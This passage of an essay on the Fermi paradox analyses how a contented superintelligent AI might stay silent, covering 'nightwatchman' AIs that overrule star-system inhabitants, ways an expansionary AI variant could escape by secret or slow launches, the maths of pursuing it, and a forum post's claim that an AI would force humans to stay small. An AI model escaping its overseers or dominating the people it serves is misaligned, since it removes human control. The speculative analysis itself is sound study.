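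Forethought proposes dealing with this by putting a superintelligent "nightwatchman" on every probe that leaves the solar system. The nightwatchman would be powerful enough to overrule everyone in the star system it reached, and would let no further probe leave without a copy of itself. Forethought wants this power in each star system because neighbouring galaxies might take millions of years to learn of a violation and respond. The inhabitants could mostly govern themselves in other matters.

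Under this plan, the risk lies in the nightwatchmen themselves. If they all share one design, a bug could affect every settled system, but using many designs makes it more likely that at least one is flawed. Forethought acknowledges this, and would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only a narrow code. Forethought was writing about human settlers, many of whom would want to leave, whereas a satisfied AI can avoid most of the danger by sending nobody and keeping its watchers at home.

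It might still want backups elsewhere. In the preprint *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, independent researcher Ivliev (2026) argues that sending them is rational whenever pV > c, where p is the chance per billion years of a catastrophe that ends a civilisation without backups, V is the value the civilisation places on survival, and c is the cost of sending them. Since c is very small for an advanced civilisation using small probes, Ivliev thinks even a small risk would justify sending some. This is a good argument for a civilisation that acts on small risks, but the satisficer above would accept a small p and do nothing.

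### What a network of watchers would look like

Guarding a star takes far fewer resources than using it. Suppose the AI keeps one watcher at every star in the Milky Way, and each uses a gigawatt, as much as the original power station produces. Together they would use about 2.5 × 10^20 watts, less than a millionth of the sun's output. An AI that used the stars fully would surround them with collectors and turn most of their light into waste heat.

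| | Thin network of watchers | Full use of resources |
|---|---|---|
| Power used at a star like the sun | 10^9 watts | up to 3.8 × 10^26 watts |
| The galaxy from far away | looks uninhabited | dim in visible light, bright in infrared |
| A star system from nearby | a few small machines, perhaps on moons or asteroids | dismantled planets and huge swarms of collectors |

Astronomers using the infrared telescope WISE have looked for galaxies that give off this much waste heat and found no obvious examples. Ivliev points out that this counts against conspicuous expansion, but not against small probes that use little power and spend most of their time dormant. Armstrong and Sandberg think claiming the universe secretly would be only slightly harder than doing it openly. The probes they describe would emit a recognisable burst of radiation as they slowed down, but it would be brief and we would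 be lucky to see it.

Ivliev suggests searching the Moon, asteroids and stable orbits for old machines. He takes the absence of any known examples as evidence that no old expanding civilisation has reached us. But he calls such searches underdeveloped, so this evidence is weak for now. A satisfied AI could have spread watchers through the galaxy without our telescopes detecting them.

### Catching a probe in flight

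An AI that decided to act only after the variant had left would need a faster probe. Suppose the variant travels at speed v1 and the pursuer leaves τ years later at speed v2. When the pursuer catches up at distance d, the variant has travelled for d/v1 years and the pursuer for d/v2 years, so d/v1 = τ + d/v2. This gives

d = v1·v2·τ/(v2 − v1).

Sandberg uses an equivalent condition to work out when a group should delay its launch to build a faster ship. If speeds are fractions of the speed of light, c, and time is in years, the distance is in light-years.

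| Variant's speed | Pursuer's speed | Distance with a 1-year head start | Distance with a 100-year head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01c | 0.1c | 0.01 | 1.1 |
| 0.5c | 0.9c | 1.1 | 113 |
| 0.99c | 0.999c | 110 | 11,000 |

The nearest star to the sun is about 4.2 light-years away, so a variant with a one-year head start, travelling at half the speed of light, would not reach another star before the pursuer caught it. At 99% of the speed of light, it could reach any of more than 20,000 stars first.

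But the pursuer can also reach the variant after it stops at a star. If the pursuer travels at least as fast and goes to the same star, it arrives no later than τ years after the variant. If the variant in the last row has a one-year head start and stops 50 light-years away, the pursuer arrives about six and a half months after it. Sandberg estimates that it takes 40 years to put a new system's resources to use, so the variant would probably not have launched anything further by then.

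Pursuit looks more promising if the AI knows where the variant went. In Sandberg's analysis, the group with the most resources wins a race it knows about, because it can send faster probes to the same destinations. The weaker group may therefore do better by launching early and in secret. A variant could also send probes to a thousand stars, and the AI would have to follow them all. Each pursuer would be another successor that might turn out expansionary.

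Because the universe is expanding, a fast enough variant with enough of a head start could escape for good by reaching a region that no later probe could enter. Armstrong, Sandberg and ÓhÉigeartaigh (*Outrunning the law*, 2015) expect competing groups in space either to flee their pursuers at a large fraction of the speed of light or to expand on a massive scale and claim as much as they can.

### Stopping it before it leaves

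A fast escape takes a lot of energy, which gives the AI a chance to notice. One of Armstrong and Sandberg's designs is a 5-kilogram probe that travels at 0.99c and carries antimatter fuel for slowing down. Launching and fuelling it would take about 3.2 × 10^18 joules, which is a century of the power station's output.

A slow escape would be easier to hide. Ivliev's example is a 10-kilogram probe travelling at 0.01c, which has as much kinetic energy as the station produces in 12.5 hours. Even if the AI noticed the launch a century late, it could send a pursuer of the same mass at 0.1c, which would overtake the probe after 1.1 light-years. The pursuer would need 52 days of the station's output.

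The variant might do better to travel slowly to a nearby asteroid and build its fast probes there. It wouldn't need the AI's power station, since a square kilometre at the Earth's distance from the sun receives more than a gigawatt of sunlight. The AI would therefore have to watch its whole solar system, but this is far easier than guarding the galaxy. Armstrong and Sandberg think fast escapes are more plausible when a civilisation already covers several star systems.

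Stopping a variant before launch therefore matters more than chasing it afterwards. Before launch, the AI has to deal with one machine in a known place, and its signals can reach the whole area it controls within hours. After launch, a single probe that the AI failed to follow could start a new population. If inspections before launch caught all but one in a thousand variants, and the misses were independent, they would reduce the 63% chance of an escape to about 0.1%.

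The AI would still have to care enough to carry out the inspections. A weak motive might be enough, since inspections would use very few resources, but the AI would have to start inspecting before the danger seemed serious, and the satisficer that let five variants leave would start too late.

### Silence across many civilisations

Even a satisfied AI that never let a variant escape would explain only its own civilisation's silence. Suppose, for illustration, that each civilisation that builds a powerful AI has a 27% chance of staying silent forever. If there are ten such civilisations and their outcomes are independent, the chance that all ten stay silent is 0.27^10, or about two in a million. If a single shared cause determines all ten outcomes, the chance is still 27%.

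An empty sky is therefore much stronger evidence against ten independent civilisations than against ten with a shared reason for silence. But silence is also certain if there are no other civilisations, so we can't infer a shared cause from silence alone.

Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, calculates how rare the exceptions would have to be. In his model, expanding civilisations or machines appear independently in different galaxies and spread at a constant speed, making everywhere they reach unsuitable for observers like us. The fraction of galaxies they have filled is

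f = 1 − e^(−X),

where X is the average number of separate expansions that could have reached a given galaxy by now. Half the universe is full when X is about 0.69, and 99.9% is full when X is ten times higher.

Assuming expansion travels at 0.1c and could have begun when the universe was 4.5 billion years old, half the universe would be full by now if one galaxy in a million had ever produced an expander. At close to the speed of light, one in a billion would be enough. If every galaxy had produced a thousand satisfied AIs, the universe would be less than half full at the slower speed only if fewer than one in a billion of those AIs had let an expansionary variant escape. If each AI had also built a million successors, the chance of an escape per successor would have to be below about one in a quadrillion.

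These figures assume independence and count only expansion that prevents observers from arising, which excludes a network of watchers that left planets alone. Kipping also accepts that our existence alone is little evidence of how full the universe is, because observers like us could live only in the remaining gaps. Under the self-indication assumption, if observers and expanders become common together, the most favoured universe in his model is about 63% full.

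Kipping mentions the "monocultural fallacy", which means explaining the silence by assuming that every civilisation behaves the same way. Ivliev similarly calls it a strong assumption that all civilisations would refuse to expand, since they need not share values. Any shared cause would have to affect civilisations that had never been in contact. A physical limit that made long-lived probes impossible would do so, but a preference for staying at home would need some reason to arise in every civilisation.

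*The Fermi Paradox Implies Domination*, a forum post, proposes that powerful AI is the reason we see no alien civilisations. It argues that building a large space industry takes so much computing power that a civilisation will create artificial general intelligence first. Humans probably wouldn't restrain themselves for long, so the AI would have to force them to stay small. A commenter objected that we don't see large AI civilisations either, so control over humans can't be the whole explanation. The author replied that a dominant AI is more likely than a biological population to have stable preferences and enforce them. That helps explain how one civilisation could stay quiet, but not why AIs with different makers would all want to stay quiet.

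Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that an early civilisation might have filled our region with probes programmed to prevent anyone else from building their own. If a satisfied AI had sent out such probes, its one decision could keep ten later civilisations quiet, so they wouldn't all have to choose restraint. But the probes could restrain only civilisations they reached in time, and the first AI would itself have had to spread across the galaxy.
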